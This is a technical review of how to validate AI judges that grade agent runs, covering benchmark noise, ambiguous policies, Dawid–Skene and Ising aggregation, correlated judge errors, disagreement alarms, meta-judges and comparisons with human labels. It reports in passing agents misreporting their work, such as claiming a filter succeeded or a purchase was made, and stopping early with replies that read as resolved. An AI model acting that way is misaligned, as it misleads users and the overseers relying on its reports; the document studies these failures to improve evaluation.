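LiveMCPBench's judge also writes new criteria for each task every time it runs. Across 23 runs of the same 95 tasks, the agent's score ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, with a standard deviation of 5.4 points, so a single run is weak evidence of small differences between agents. If each task succeeded independently with the average probability, the standard deviation would be about 4.7 points. The agent also started afresh in each run, so the experiment can't separate the agent's variation from the judge's.

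The error rates are rough because the review covered only one agent per benchmark, and the paper doesn't report how often the experts agreed before discussion. The example about flights also appears under a retail benchmark, which suggests some confusion in the records. Vaghasiya and colleagues also have their own benchmark to promote. Even so, the rates are high enough to affect any comparison with a judge. On the BFCL runs, a judge that always agreed with the experts would match the program only 80% of the time.

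However, errors in the program don't explain Im's result. The benchmark disagreed with the annotators on about 18% of runs. A judge that always matched the annotators would therefore have agreed with the benchmark on about 82%, but the actual judge agreed on 56%.

Sometimes no single verdict is right. Cao (2026), in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, examined τ²-bench's airline policy and found that in 7 of 50 tasks an agent could defend more than one action, though the benchmark accepts only one. The policy allows compensation for a delayed flight "after confirming the facts and changing or cancelling the reservation", but it's unclear whether a customer who keeps the reservation is eligible. One task treats such a customer as eligible, and all 12 runs by three models failed it.

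GPT-5 succeeded in 32% of its runs on the seven tasks and 65% on the others. For Kimi K2 Thinking and Mistral Large 3, the gap was about five points. Leaving out the seven tasks would raise GPT-5's overall score by 4.5 points and the other agents' scores by less than one point, so an ambiguous policy can distort comparisons between agents. Seven tasks is a small sample, though, and Cao decided which readings of the policy were defensible. The ambiguity may also help explain why Sol marked so many correct runs as failures when it had the policy, since a judge that takes the strictest reading of each clause will reject reasonable conduct.

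The benchmark's developers have since revised 29 of the 50 airline tasks, including all seven, in a version called τ³-bench, but they left the policy unchanged. The expected answers for two of the revised tasks now conflict on whether a customer may upgrade a basic ticket in order to change the flight. Cao recommends checking each clause for gaps before writing expected answers. The retail tasks had two such gaps, but neither affected a score because the tools blocked the disputed actions.

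Final-state scoring also passes runs that break a rule but reach the correct final state, like the refund without an eligibility check, so a judge that correctly flags such a run will agree less with the benchmark. According to Advani, *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) found procedural violations in 27% to 78% of the runs that τ-bench had counted as successes. That study found the violations using a judge with access to the policy, so its figures may include many false alarms like Sol's.

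### How far the result carries

A judge's agreement with code-based scoring can vary widely even within one benchmark. In Im's study, the same judge agreed with the final-state scoring on 48.8% of GPT-4.1 mini's airline runs and 68.3% of GPT-4.1's retail runs. A developer who had tested the judge only on retail tasks would have overestimated its agreement on airline tasks.

A judge can also do well on one question about a run and poorly on another. Checking whether an agent followed a written policy is often harder to program than checking whether it reached the right final state. When the question was whether the agent had handled the task correctly, Sol without the policy matched the annotators on 73.7% of runs, well above the 56.8% for always answering "yes". When the question was whether the agent had followed the policy, it matched them on 59.9%, below the 68.8% for always answering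 "yes". The second comparison is less certain because the annotators often disagreed with each other about the policy, but it is still a reason not to treat success on the first question as evidence about the second.

Which judge is best can depend on whether it has a reference. In Verma and colleagues' tests, QwQ-32B was the best judge in 10 of 15 combinations of agent and difficulty when it had the reference, and in none without it. A company that won't have references in production should therefore test its judge without them, on tasks as similar as possible to those that code can't grade.

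A poor result is easier to generalize than a good one. There is little reason to trust a judge with subtler faults if it misses an unauthorized cancellation in the list of calls, but a judge that catches every such cancellation may still be unable to tell whether an agent gave a customer misleading advice. This limitation matters most for a company that uses code wherever it can, as Vaghasiya and colleagues recommend, because the company will need the judge only for questions that code can't answer, and this comparison can't test the judge directly on those.

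## Estimating a judge's errors from agreement among judges

When no program can grade the trajectories, a developer can run several judges on them and count how often the judges agree. If two judges give opposite pass-or-fail verdicts on a trajectory, one of them must be wrong, but if they agree, they may both be right or both be wrong. With three judges and some assumptions about their errors, the developer can calculate each judge's accuracy from the agreement rates alone.

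### Three judges and three agreement rates

The simplest version assumes that each judge is as accurate on correct trajectories as on faulty ones and that the judges err independently, meaning that one judge's error doesn't change the probability that another errs.

Suppose judge A is right with probability p and judge B with probability q. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate a is pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). Doubling this and subtracting one gives:

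2a − 1 = (2p − 1)(2q − 1)

The quantity 2p − 1 is 0 for a judge that guesses and 1 for a perfect judge. One pair of judges gives one equation with two unknowns, which has many solutions. Adding a third judge, C, gives three equations with three unknowns.

| Pair | Agreement | 2a − 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| A and C | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| B and C | 0.62 | 0.24 |

Multiplying the first two values and dividing by the third cancels the terms for B and C, leaving (2p − 1)² for judge A. This equals 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24, or 0.64, so 2p − 1 is 0.8 and A's accuracy is 0.90. Dividing 0.48 and 0.32 by 0.8 gives 2p − 1 values of 0.6 for B and 0.4 for C, so their accuracies are 0.80 and 0.70.

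But the square of −0.8 is also 0.64, so there is a mirror solution in which the accuracies are 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30. Three judges with these accuracies would agree at exactly the same rates, so the developer has to assume that the judges are mostly right, or check them on a few trajectories with known faults.

The result is also sensitive to chance. With 100 trajectories, the agreement between B and C could easily be 0.57 instead of 0.62, and A's estimated accuracy would then be 102%. In a large sample, an impossible value like this suggests that one of the assumptions is false.

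The formula can be badly wrong when judges are not equally accurate on correct and faulty trajectories. If three judges each pass 95% of trajectories at random, any two of them agree 90.5% of the time, and the formula gives each an accuracy of 95%. If half the trajectories are faulty, their true accuracy is 50%. This could happen in practice, since Im's GPT-4.1 mini judge passed about 95% of customer-service runs. *A logical alarm for misaligned binary classifiers* (Corrada-Emmanuel, Parker and Bharadwaj, 2024) identifies the same flaw in an earlier published method. That method multiplied the judges' overall error rates, but even when errors are independent, this is valid only for error rates measured separately on correct and faulty items.

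### The Dawid–Skene model

Three judges are enough to drop the assumption of equal accuracy. Their verdicts on a trajectory can form eight patterns, from three passes to three flags. The pattern frequencies add up to one, so seven are independent. There are also seven unknowns: the share of faulty trajectories and each judge's recall and false-alarm rate. Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues show that if the judges err independently, two solutions fit the frequencies, the true one and a mirror image that swaps faulty and correct trajectories. Suppose 20% of trajectories are faulty, and a judge flags 80% of those and 10% of the correct ones. In the mirror solution, 80% are faulty, and the judge flags 10% of those and 80% of the correct ones.

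The general form of this method is the Dawid–Skene model, which Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published in 1979 to estimate the error rates of doctors reviewing medical charts. It works with any number of judges and verdicts. Each judge has a confusion matrix, a table that gives the probability of each verdict for each true label. For the judge just described, the matrix is:

| True label | Judge flags | Judge passes |
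|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Correct | 0.10 | 0.90 |

Nobody knows the true labels or the matrices at the start, but either would make the other easy to estimate. The fitting algorithm, called expectation–maximization, therefore alternates between them:

1. It starts with provisional labels, such as the majority vote on each trajectory.
2. It treats these labels as true and calculates each judge's confusion matrix and the share of faulty trajectories.
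3. It uses the matrices to recalculate the probability that each trajectory is faulty.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

In step 3, an accurate judge can outweigh two weaker ones. Suppose 20% of trajectories are faulty. One judge has a recall of 0.90 and a false-alarm rate of 0.05, and the other two each have 0.60 and 0.30. If the first judge flags a trajectory and the others pass it, the odds that it is faulty are (0.2/0.8) × (0.90/0.05) × (0.40/0.70)², or about 1.47 to 1, which is a probability of about 60%. In the next round of step 2, this trajectory counts as 0.6 of a faulty one and 0.4 of a correct one.

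Starting from the majority vote usually leads the algorithm to the solution in which most judges are mostly right. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (Zhang and Martinez, 2026) rules out the mirror solution more formally, by requiring the judge to accept good items more often than bad ones. If a judge does the opposite, the method returns the mirror solution. If it accepts both equally often, its verdicts contain no information about how many items are bad.

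### Judges that make the same errors

Both methods fail when judges share their errors. Suppose three judges are each 80% accurate and are wrong on exactly the same trajectories. They always agree, so 2a − 1 is 1 for every pair and the formula gives each judge an accuracy of 100%. The Dawid–Skene algorithm starts with a majority vote that matches every judge on every trajectory, so it finds no errors in step 2 and stops.

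No other method that uses only the verdicts could do better. If 10% of the trajectories are faulty, these judges flag 26% of the set (8% faulty and 18% correct). Three perfect judges would produce the same pattern of verdicts if 26% of the trajectories were faulty.

Developers can cause this problem by showing all the judges the same limited part of the trajectory. Three judges that read only the agent's reply may all pass the refund that was issued without an eligibility check, and adding more such judges would raise confidence in the verdict without making it more accurate.

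*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, May 2026) measured how often judges share errors. The nine judges came from seven model families and included Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. In the main test, they read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and a judge counted as wrong if it disagreed with their most common answer.

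The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means that both err on exactly the same items. A formula from survey statistics converts this into an effective number of independent votes:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × average correlation)

The nine judges together are worth 2.18 independent votes. With the same average correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.6. The judges were unanimous on 319 items, and 9.1% of those verdicts were wrong. If their errors had been independent, about 0.02% would have been wrong.

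Kohli repeated the test on three other datasets. SNLI has the same task as the main dataset, MNLI. The task in AlphaNLI is to choose which of two hypotheses better explains a situation, and the task in RewardBench is to choose the better of two chatbot answers.

| Dataset | Average error correlation | Majority vote, if errors were independent | Actual majority vote | Dawid–Skene | Best single judge |
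|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.39 | 94.0% | 72.0% | 70.7% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 0.35 | 91.7% | 77.7% | 77.6% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 0.33 | 96.3% | 88.7% | 89.5% | 91.2% |
| RewardBench | 0.44 | 99.5% | 92.7% | 92.7% | 95.5% |

Dawid–Skene beat the majority vote on only one of the four datasets. The best single judge beat both on three of them, though a developer without labels wouldn't know which judge was best.

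People often disagree about these sentence pairs, so some of the shared errors may be reasonable answers. But on the 179 MNLI items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were still worth only 2.67 votes. None of the judges is among the strongest models of late 2026, and the tasks used short texts, so the correlation on agent trajectories could be higher or lower.

Even moderate correlation between judges' errors distorts the estimates. If three judges are each 80% accurate and their errors have a correlation of 0.39, any two agree about 80% of the time instead of the 68% expected from independent errors. The simple formula, which assumes independent errors, then gives an accuracy of 89% for each judge.

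### Different models, prompts and samples

Choosing judges from different companies lowers the correlation between them only slightly. In Kohli's main test, the average correlation was about 0.44 for models from the same family and 0.39 for models from different families. The most strongly correlated pair, at 0.60, was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the judges to reason before answering raised the average from 0.39 to 0.46.

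*SynthAVE* (2026), which used language models to check labels for e-commerce data, found a larger gap between error correlations within and across model families. Its 21 judges, some of which were the same model with a different prompt, had an average error correlation of 0.53 within a family and 0.34 across families. Together they were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. The panel was still more accurate than any of its members, unlike Kohli's, so a panel with correlated errors can be useful. But Verma and colleagues' jury of six judges did no better than GPT-5.4 alone.

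Asking one judge repeatedly provides even less independent evidence. Yang and colleagues sampled the same model several times on LLMBar and found error correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models. For Qwen3 1.7B, going from one vote to five raised accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%. A developer who knows the correlation can predict how little a jury will gain. A formula that included the correlation was typically off by 0.8 percentage points from the jury's actual accuracy, while one that assumed independence was off by 7.8.

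Zhang and Martinez tested what this does to estimated error rates. Each of seven open-weight models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, judged ten times whether an answer matched a reference answer. On a set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the ten verdicts were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. A method that assumed independence underestimated the judge's total error rate in all 42 combinations of model, prompt and dataset. Its 95% intervals for how often the judge accepted wrong answers never contained the true value.

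A developer can measure the correlation between judges' errors on trajectories with injected faults and on the clean originals, where the right verdicts are known. If two judges miss the same injected faults, their agreement on ordinary runs deserves less weight. The correlation may differ somewhat on ordinary runs, because natural faults can be harder to detect.

### Models that allow for dependence

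Some statistical models are designed to estimate the dependence along with their other parameters. Zhang and Martinez add one parameter to their model for the correlation between repeated verdicts on the same item. On the balanced set, 90% of the new model's 95% intervals contained the true value, both for the share of right answers and for the rate of accepting wrong ones. The extra parameter raises the minimum number of verdicts per item from three to five. The method also can't work if the judge always repeats its verdict, because the repetitions then add no information.

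*Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) represents dependence between judges with an Ising model, which has a number for each judge's tendency to vote "yes" and a number for each pair's tendency to vote "yes" together. In the fuller version, both sets of numbers can differ between items whose true label is "yes" and those whose true label is "no". This allows the model to give less weight to agreement between judges that usually fail together.

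They tested it in February 2026 with six judges, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1. The judges decided whether a passage answered a question, whether a comment was toxic and whether a news summary was accurate. The table shows how often each method's combined verdict was right.

| Task | Fuller Ising model | Ising model with the same pair effects for both labels | Weighted vote assuming independence | Majority vote |
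|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 90% | 88% | 82% | 80% |
| Toxicity | 79% | 77% | 72% | 69% |
| Summaries | 68% | 64% | 61% | 60% |

The fuller model beat the weighted vote by seven or eight points, a larger gain than Dawid–Skene made over majority voting in any of Kohli's tests. It assumes that dependence between judges is pairwise and that items are independent. With six judges it has 43 parameters, and the researchers used 1,000 to 3,000 unlabelled items per task. They have no proof that their fitting procedure finds the right values, and they suggest checking the result on a small labelled set. The gains are for the combined verdicts, so they don't establish how well the model estimates each judge's error rate.

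*AGORA* (Ahn, December 2026) addresses unequal reliability by estimating how lenient each judge is and how sharply the judge's ratings rise with quality. It borrows from the theory of educational testing. On a five-point scale, it needs five numbers per judge for each aspect of quality, while Dawid–Skene needs 20. It is sometimes a better choice than Dawid–Skene for small sets of ratings. It doesn't model dependence among judges, because it assumes that their ratings are independent once the item's quality is fixed.

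Ahn tested *AGORA* on summaries, dialogue and translations with random panels of five judges. With 50 items, its scores' correlation with human ratings was 0.009 to 0.027 higher than that of a simple average of the judges' scores, and 0.026 to 0.031 higher than Dawid–Skene's. With all the items, its lead over Dawid–Skene shrank to between 0.001 and 0.012. It usually beat the average even when two judges came from the same family, but shared errors affect the average too. Ahn acknowledges that the method inherits any bias all the judges share.

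*Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (Ba, Mancenido and Pan, 2026) introduces SCUR, a risk score meant to flag the verdicts that a panel of judges is likely to get wrong. The score rises when the panel is divided, when a judge's confidence differs from what the other judges' verdicts would predict, and when verdicts change after an edit such as swapping the order of two answers. The last of these signals can reveal that the judges share a position bias even when they all agree.

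On a set of human preferences between chatbot answers, the majority vote was wrong on 34.3% of items. Its error rate was 19.5% in the half that SCUR ranked safest and 22.2% in the half with the highest certainty under Dawid–Skene. SCUR's advantage was about three or four percentage points on each of five benchmarks. A company can use SCUR's score to help choose which verdicts a person should review, but the score only ranks verdicts and doesn't estimate an error rate.

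### An alarm that doesn't assume independence

Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues look for contradictions instead of estimating accuracy. They use the number of items that each judge passes to test whether all the judges could meet a minimum standard. The test makes no assumption about whether the judges err independently.

Suppose one judge passes 90 of 100 trajectories and another passes 40. Could both be at least 75% accurate on correct trajectories and at least 75% accurate on faulty ones? Let g be the unknown number of correct trajectories. A judge that meets this standard passes at least 0.75g trajectories. It passes at most 25 + 0.75g, which is all g correct trajectories plus a quarter of the 100 − g faulty ones.

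- The first judge passes 90, so 25 + 0.75g must be at least 90, and g must be at least 87.
- The second judge passes 40, so 0.75g can't exceed 40, and g can't exceed 53.

No value of g satisfies both conditions, so at least one judge falls short of the standard. More generally, if the shares of trajectories that two judges pass differ by d, at least one judge is at most 1 − d accurate on at least one kind of trajectory. Here d is 0.50, so at least one judge is at most 50% accurate on at least one kind.

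In a real example, three models checked 281 answers to arithmetic problems. Mistral Large marked 27 as wrong and GPT-4 Turbo marked 234, so they couldn't both have judged more than half of the right answers and more than half of the wrong answers correctly. The answer key shows that neither did, since Mistral Large caught only 11% of the wrong answers and GPT-4 Turbo accepted only 48% of the right ones. The third model, Claude Haiku, marked 146 as wrong. Comparing it with Mistral Large would not have triggered the alarm at 50%, although Mistral Large missed nearly all the wrong answers.

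The rule also works on the agent trajectories from Mohammadi's test. Llama 3.1 8B flagged 397 of 400 runs and the step-checking Qwen judge flagged 257, so they couldn't both be more than 65% accurate on both kinds of run. That would have revealed a problem without any labels. But the reply-only Qwen judge flagged about 216 runs, close enough to 257 that the alarm wouldn't go off at any standard up to about 90%, even though this judge was far less accurate than that.

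### The 25-comparison example

Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges*, applies the alarm to judges that choose between two answers or call a tie. The example uses 25 comparisons from MT-Bench. The researchers who built that benchmark preferred the first answer 5 times and the second 10 times, and called 10 ties. GPT-4's totals were 4, 18 and 3. (This paper swaps the two graders' names in places, which doesn't affect the arithmetic.)

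The paper concludes that the graders can't both be more than 50% accurate on all three verdicts. A later version, Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety*, puts the limit at 46%. The published totals don't support either figure, as this possible answer key shows:

| Verdict | Comparisons in the answer key | MT-Bench researchers right | GPT-4 right |
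|---|---|---|---|
| First answer is better | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Second answer is better | 15 | 10 | 15 |
| Tie | 4 | 4 | 3 |

Both graders' totals fit this key if the researchers called six other comparisons ties and GPT-4 chose the second answer in three others. Each grader would then be at least 67% accurate on every verdict, so the alarm goes off only if the required accuracy is above two-thirds. The method is sound, but users should check the calculation by looking for an answer key that satisfies the standard.

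Even a correct calculation gives only an upper limit. Corrada-Emmanuel reports that GPT-4 was right on about 14% of the comparisons that human experts called ties, far below the limit.

The alarm also can't identify which judge is at fault, because under a different answer key it could be the other one. It doesn't go off when the judges make the same errors. Two judges can even have identical totals and disagree on every item, for example if each passes a different half of the trajectories. Comparing their verdicts item by item reveals this. In each disagreement one of the two judges is wrong, so if they disagree on 40% of trajectories, their error rates add up to at least 40%, and one of them is wrong at least 20% of the time.

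### Judges that grade other judges

Another way to check a judge is to have a second model read its verdict and reasoning. *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira, 2026) surveys this practice and calls the second model a meta-judge. Some meta-judges score each verdict so that software can discard those below a threshold. Others read several verdicts and choose the best or write a new one.

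The survey describes one system in which several models scored verdicts and discarded the weak ones. This raised precision on JudgeBench, a test of judges, by more than 15%. In another study, meta-judges showed a modest improvement in position bias. Silva and colleagues list cost, sensitivity to prompts and shared biases among models as remaining problems.

Shared biases make the errors of a judge and a meta-judge dependent, the same problem that invalidates agreement-based estimates. Suppose each is wrong on 20% of trajectories. If their errors were independent, the meta-judge would repeat a fifth of the judge's errors. With the correlation of 0.39 that Kohli measured, it would repeat about half. Reading the judge's reasoning could increase the dependence further, since a persuasive explanation may lead the meta-judge to accept a wrong verdict. The meta-judge's own accuracy is also unknown,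 and so would be the accuracy of any third model added to check it.

A developer can test a meta-judge on damaged trajectories by making two copies of each, one with a correct verdict and one with a wrong verdict, both supported by plausible reasoning. A useful meta-judge will reject the wrong verdicts much more often than the correct ones. The developer can also ask the meta-judge for its own verdict before showing it the attached one, to measure how often the attached reasoning changes its verdict.

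## Whether these checks predict agreement with people

Careful readers may disagree with a judge even if it repeats its verdicts, catches injected faults and ignores irrelevant edits. Repeating verdicts is clearly not enough, since Im's GPT-4.1 mini judge repeated its verdicts on 98.2% of runs but agreed with human annotators on only about 60%. There is less evidence about the other two tests, because few researchers have run them on judges they also compared with people.

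### Tests derived from a scorer's purpose

*SANE* (Ludwick and Hsiao, 2026) made such a comparison for 11 judges. Its system writes tests to suit what each scorer is meant to measure, because an edit that adds detail, for example, should lower a score for concision but may raise one for coverage. Dev and colleagues' Judge Reliability Harness instead uses one fixed library of edits for every scorer.

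SANE starts from six general requirements. One is monotonicity, which means that adding more of what the scorer measures should not lower the score. The system then works in four steps:

1. A language model reads the scorer's stated purpose, its code and some sample inputs, and lists the abilities the scorer needs. A toxicity scorer, for example, has to recognize insults that contain no swear words.
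2. For each ability, the model writes a recipe, which consists of an edit and its expected effect on the score.
3. The model applies the recipe to sample texts. In one case it took a neutral summary about a neighbourhood group and added that anything sent to the group should be in very large print, with pictures. The toxicity score should not fall.
4. A second model votes three times on whether the recipe fits the scorer's purpose, whether the new text follows the recipe, and whether the expected effect applies. Only cases that pass all three checks count.

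Across five scorers, SANE produced 108 usable recipes and the fixed library produced 7. Ludwick and Hsiao grouped the test cases by recipe and kept a group if most of ten sampled cases were valid. By this standard, 31 of SANE's groups exposed a fault in a scorer, compared with 10 from the fixed library. When all ten cases had to be valid, the counts fell to 8 for SANE and 7 for the fixed library.

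Ludwick and Hsiao compared one scorer with human labels. It scores faithfulness, which is whether a summary stays true to its source. They ran it with 11 models as the judge and ranked the models twice, first by how many test cases they passed and then by how well their scores separated faithful from unfaithful summaries in 777 human-labelled examples from the FaithBench benchmark. A rank correlation is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated.

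| Tests | Test cases | Rank correlation with the human-labelled ranking |
|---|---|---|
| SANE | 165 | 0.852 |
| Judge Reliability Harness | 55 | 0.100 |

This is the best available evidence that label-free tests can predict agreement with people, but it comes from only 11 models, so the rough 95% intervals are wide: 0.50 to 0.96 for SANE and −0.55 to 0.67 for the fixed library. The fixed library also had only a third as many cases, and most models passed a similarly high share of them, so chance had more influence on the models' ranking.

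A highly ranked judge isn't necessarily a good one, either. Ludwick and Hsiao's own faithfulness scorer had an AUROC of 0.707 on FaithBench, where guessing scores 0.5. Developers also often have to choose between two prompts for one model, which is a different problem from ranking 11 models.

The experiment was also limited to summaries and did not include agent trajectories. The same procedure could in principle produce tests for a judge of refund runs, such as removing the eligibility check, which should lower the score, or swapping two lookups, which should not change it. It is unknown whether the results would predict agreement with people.

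### An agent's own mistakes

Injected faults predict a judge's performance in practice only if they resemble the mistakes agents really make. Mohammadi examined this by running 60 episodes on the simulated support desk with Qwen2.5 14B as the agent, instead of the script used in the main tests. A program labelled the episodes by its eight rules and by whether the case ended correctly, so this test does not compare the judge with people.

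The program flagged 13 episodes, all of them early stops. They were all ten cases in which the shop had already refunded the order and three in which the order belonged to someone else. The agent should have escalated all 13.

The step-checking judge flagged 6 of these 13 early stops, compared with 44 of 50 injected ones. In all seven episodes it missed, the agent looked up the order, stopped, and sent a reply that read as if the problem had been resolved. The injected early stops end with a promise to investigate and get back to the customer, which makes the unfinished work easier to notice.

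The step-checking judge also lost its lead over the judge that saw only the reply:

| | Step-checking judge | Reply-only judge |
|---|---|---|
| Paired discrimination on 300 injected faults | 0.84 | 0.15 |
| Agent's early stops flagged | 6 of 13 | 11 of 13 |
| Agent's other episodes flagged | 4 of 47 | 18 of 47 |
| Difference between these two flag rates | 0.38 | 0.46 |

The mix of faults is probably the main reason. Two-thirds of the injected faults left the reply unchanged, so the reply-only judge could not detect them. The only faults the program found in the agent's episodes were early stops, which change the reply.

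Thirteen episodes are too few to decide which judge is better, especially since ten of them nearly repeat the same mistake. The same model also acted as agent and judge. The program can't detect wrong tools or invented promises, so the agent may have made other mistakes that nobody counted.

Programs can fail on real runs in the same way. Mohammadi wrote an extra rule requiring the agent to make its calls in the same order as the script. The rule caught all 50 injected wrong-tool faults and raised no false alarms on the scripted runs. But it flagged 27 of the 47 agent episodes that the other rules had passed, 25 of them because the agent escalated more than once.

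Software testers have long argued about whether seeded faults can stand in for real ones. *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (Just, Jalali and colleagues, 2014) found that test suites that caught more seeded faults also tended to catch more real ones, but that some real faults had no seeded counterpart. The seven early stops that Mohammadi's judge missed had no seeded counterpart either, because the injector never made an early stop with a confident reply. A developer can reduce this problem by reading some of the agent's own failures and injecting faults like them.

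### When people rank the judges differently

A judge that agrees with a program may not be the one that agrees most with people. Verma and colleagues had annotators check their program's scores on 120 hard tasks. Where an annotator rejected a score, the researchers substituted a corrected one, and they then measured how closely each judge matched the program and the annotators:

| Judge | Alignment with the program | Alignment with the annotators |
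|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 82.9% | 74.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 82.2% | 79.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 79.0% | 70.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 78.7% | 71.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.3% | 68.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 78.1% | 74.5% |

QwQ-32B drops from first to third (fourth, according to the paper's text), and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rises from last to second. The rank correlation between the two columns is 0.26. Verma and colleagues recommend GPT-OSS-120B to teams that care most about matching human judgment.

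The second column is hard to trust, however. The annotators rejected only 35 of 480 scores. Even if every correction had changed a score from 0 to 1, a judge's average could have moved by at most 7.3 points, but four of the six judges lost more. The researchers may have calculated the two columns differently. Each task also had only one annotator, who saw the program's scores first. The result is a reason to test a judge against people as well as programs, but it is weak evidence about which of these six judges is best.

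### How closely judges match people on agent runs

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) is the largest of these comparisons with human labels. Six experts labelled 1,302 runs by four web agents on five benchmarks, recording whether the agent succeeded, caused side effects or got stuck repeating itself. A second annotator labelled one agent's runs on one benchmark and agreed with the first about whether the agent succeeded in 89.3% of them.

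GPT-4o had the highest precision of the 12 judges, 69.8%, meaning that the experts agreed with 69.8% of its success verdicts. It recognized 83.1% of the runs the experts called successful. The benchmarks' own rules had a higher precision, 83.8%, but recognized only 55.9% of successful runs. For example, one rule failed an agent for answering a question about the nearest national park in a full sentence, because the rule accepted only the park's name.

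Some of the judge's errors resemble the ones Mohammadi found. In one run, a user asked an agent to buy a box of cereal. The agent only added it to the cart, but the judge wrote that the agent had purchased it. In another run, the agent failed several times to apply a search filter, then stated that it had succeeded, and the judge accepted this claim.

The comparison also shows a risk in checking a judge against a program. The table gives the success rates of two agents according to the experts, the GPT-4o judge and the rules:

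| Benchmark | Agent | Experts | Judge | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | GPT-4o | 42.3% | 50.0% | 25.6% |
| WebArena | Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 52.6% | 29.5% |
| WorkArena++ | GPT-4o | 18.4% | 11.5% | 4.6% |
| WorkArena++ | Qwen2.5-VL | 13.8% | 14.9% | 11.5% |

On both benchmarks, Qwen2.5-VL scored higher than GPT-4o with both the judge and the rules, but the experts rated GPT-4o higher. A developer without the experts' labels could easily have taken the agreement between the judge and the rules as confirmation that Qwen2.5-VL was better.

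Newer judges do much better on these runs. *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation* (Gan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested several judges on 200 of them. GPT-4o had an AUROC of 0.753, Claude Sonnet 5 had 0.905 and GPT-5.6 Sol had 0.929. GPT-4o's scores were obtained with a different method, but Gemini 2.5 Pro used the same method as the two newer models and also had an AUROC of 0.753. The 70% ceiling on precision therefore describes the judges of early 2025.

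A judge can also flag the right step for the wrong reason. Pisupati and colleagues had their three annotators label each flagged error as correct, correctly located but poorly reasoned, or not an error. For the strongest judge, about 88% of all flags were in the right place, and about 65% of all flags also had sound reasoning. More capable judges and longer reasoning improved agreement with the annotators.

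The annotators were consistent with each other (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.78), but this comes from only 15 trajectories, and reading the judge's explanation first may have led them to similar answers. They also saw the whole run, while the judge saw only what had happened up to the step it was judging. Some flags that looked reasonable at that step may have turned out to be wrong given the full run.

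People can also check the tasks instead of the runs. For *MM-ToolSandBox* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026), experts corrected and verified 258 tasks in which agents work from images, including the conditions for success. Code then compares the final state with the expected one, and a judge assesses how the agent got there. Another judge checks whether the simulated user behaved coherently, since incoherent input from the user can make an agent fail. Verifying the tasks makes the expected answers more trustworthy, but it can't by itself establish that the judges are right.

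### When more than one verdict is reasonable

Comparing a judge with people is harder when people disagree for good reasons. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies cases where the scoring instructions allow several readings, so a careful rater could defend more than one verdict. An earlier title referred to "the absence of gold labels", meaning that no single label is correct, but the method still needs human raters.

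Suppose a rubric requires the agent to have "fully informed" a customer about a refund. The agent confirmed the $40 refund but didn't mention that the bank may take a few days. One rater passes the reply because the customer knows the refund went through, and another fails it because the customer may expect the money today. If each rater has to choose one verdict, the record shows a disagreement, and a majority vote makes one defensible reading the right answer, so a judge that chose the other would be marked wrong.

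Guerdan and colleagues instead ask raters to select every verdict they consider reasonable. If both raters select "pass" and "fail" for this reply, neither verdict counts against the judge. If both select only "fail" for a run in which the agent paid without checking eligibility, a judge that passes it is clearly wrong. Forced choices can also make a good judge look bad if people tend to resolve doubtful cases one way and the judge resolves them the other.

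Im's annotators agreed in only 74.2% of runs on whether the agent had followed the policy. If many of the disagreements were over ambiguous clauses, a judge's low agreement with the final policy labels would overstate its errors. A developer can check for this ambiguity by asking the annotators whether they would accept the opposite verdict.

### What a labelled sample buys

Most companies can afford to label some trajectories. Gan and colleagues ask how much of the reviewing a judge could then take over. They let the judge automatically reject the runs it considers most likely to have failed and send the rest to people. The aim is to reject as many runs as possible while keeping the share of successes among the rejected runs below a chosen limit, such as 10%, with 95% confidence. The procedure has five steps:

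1. People or a trusted program label a set of runs, and the judge gives each run a score for how likely it is to have succeeded.
2. The developer sets 40 candidate cut-offs. Each would reject every run that scores at or below it.
3. For each cut-off, a program draws tasks at random many times, with repeats allowed, and always keeps all the runs of a task together. After each draw it calculates the share of successes among the rejected runs.
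4. A cut-off passes if this share stays within 10% in all but 0.125% of the draws. That is the permitted 5% divided by 40, which allows for having tried 40 cut-offs.
5. The developer uses the passing cut-off that rejects the most runs.

The program draws whole tasks because runs of the same task tend to succeed or fail together. If an order has a confusing return policy, five agents may all mishandle it, and the fifth failure adds little information. Kohli's formula for independent votes applies here too, with runs of one task replacing the judges and the correlation between their outcomes replacing the correlation between errors. In Gan and colleagues' terminal dataset, 13 tasks had 40 runs each and the correlation was 0.43, so the 520 runs gave about as much information as 30 independent ones.

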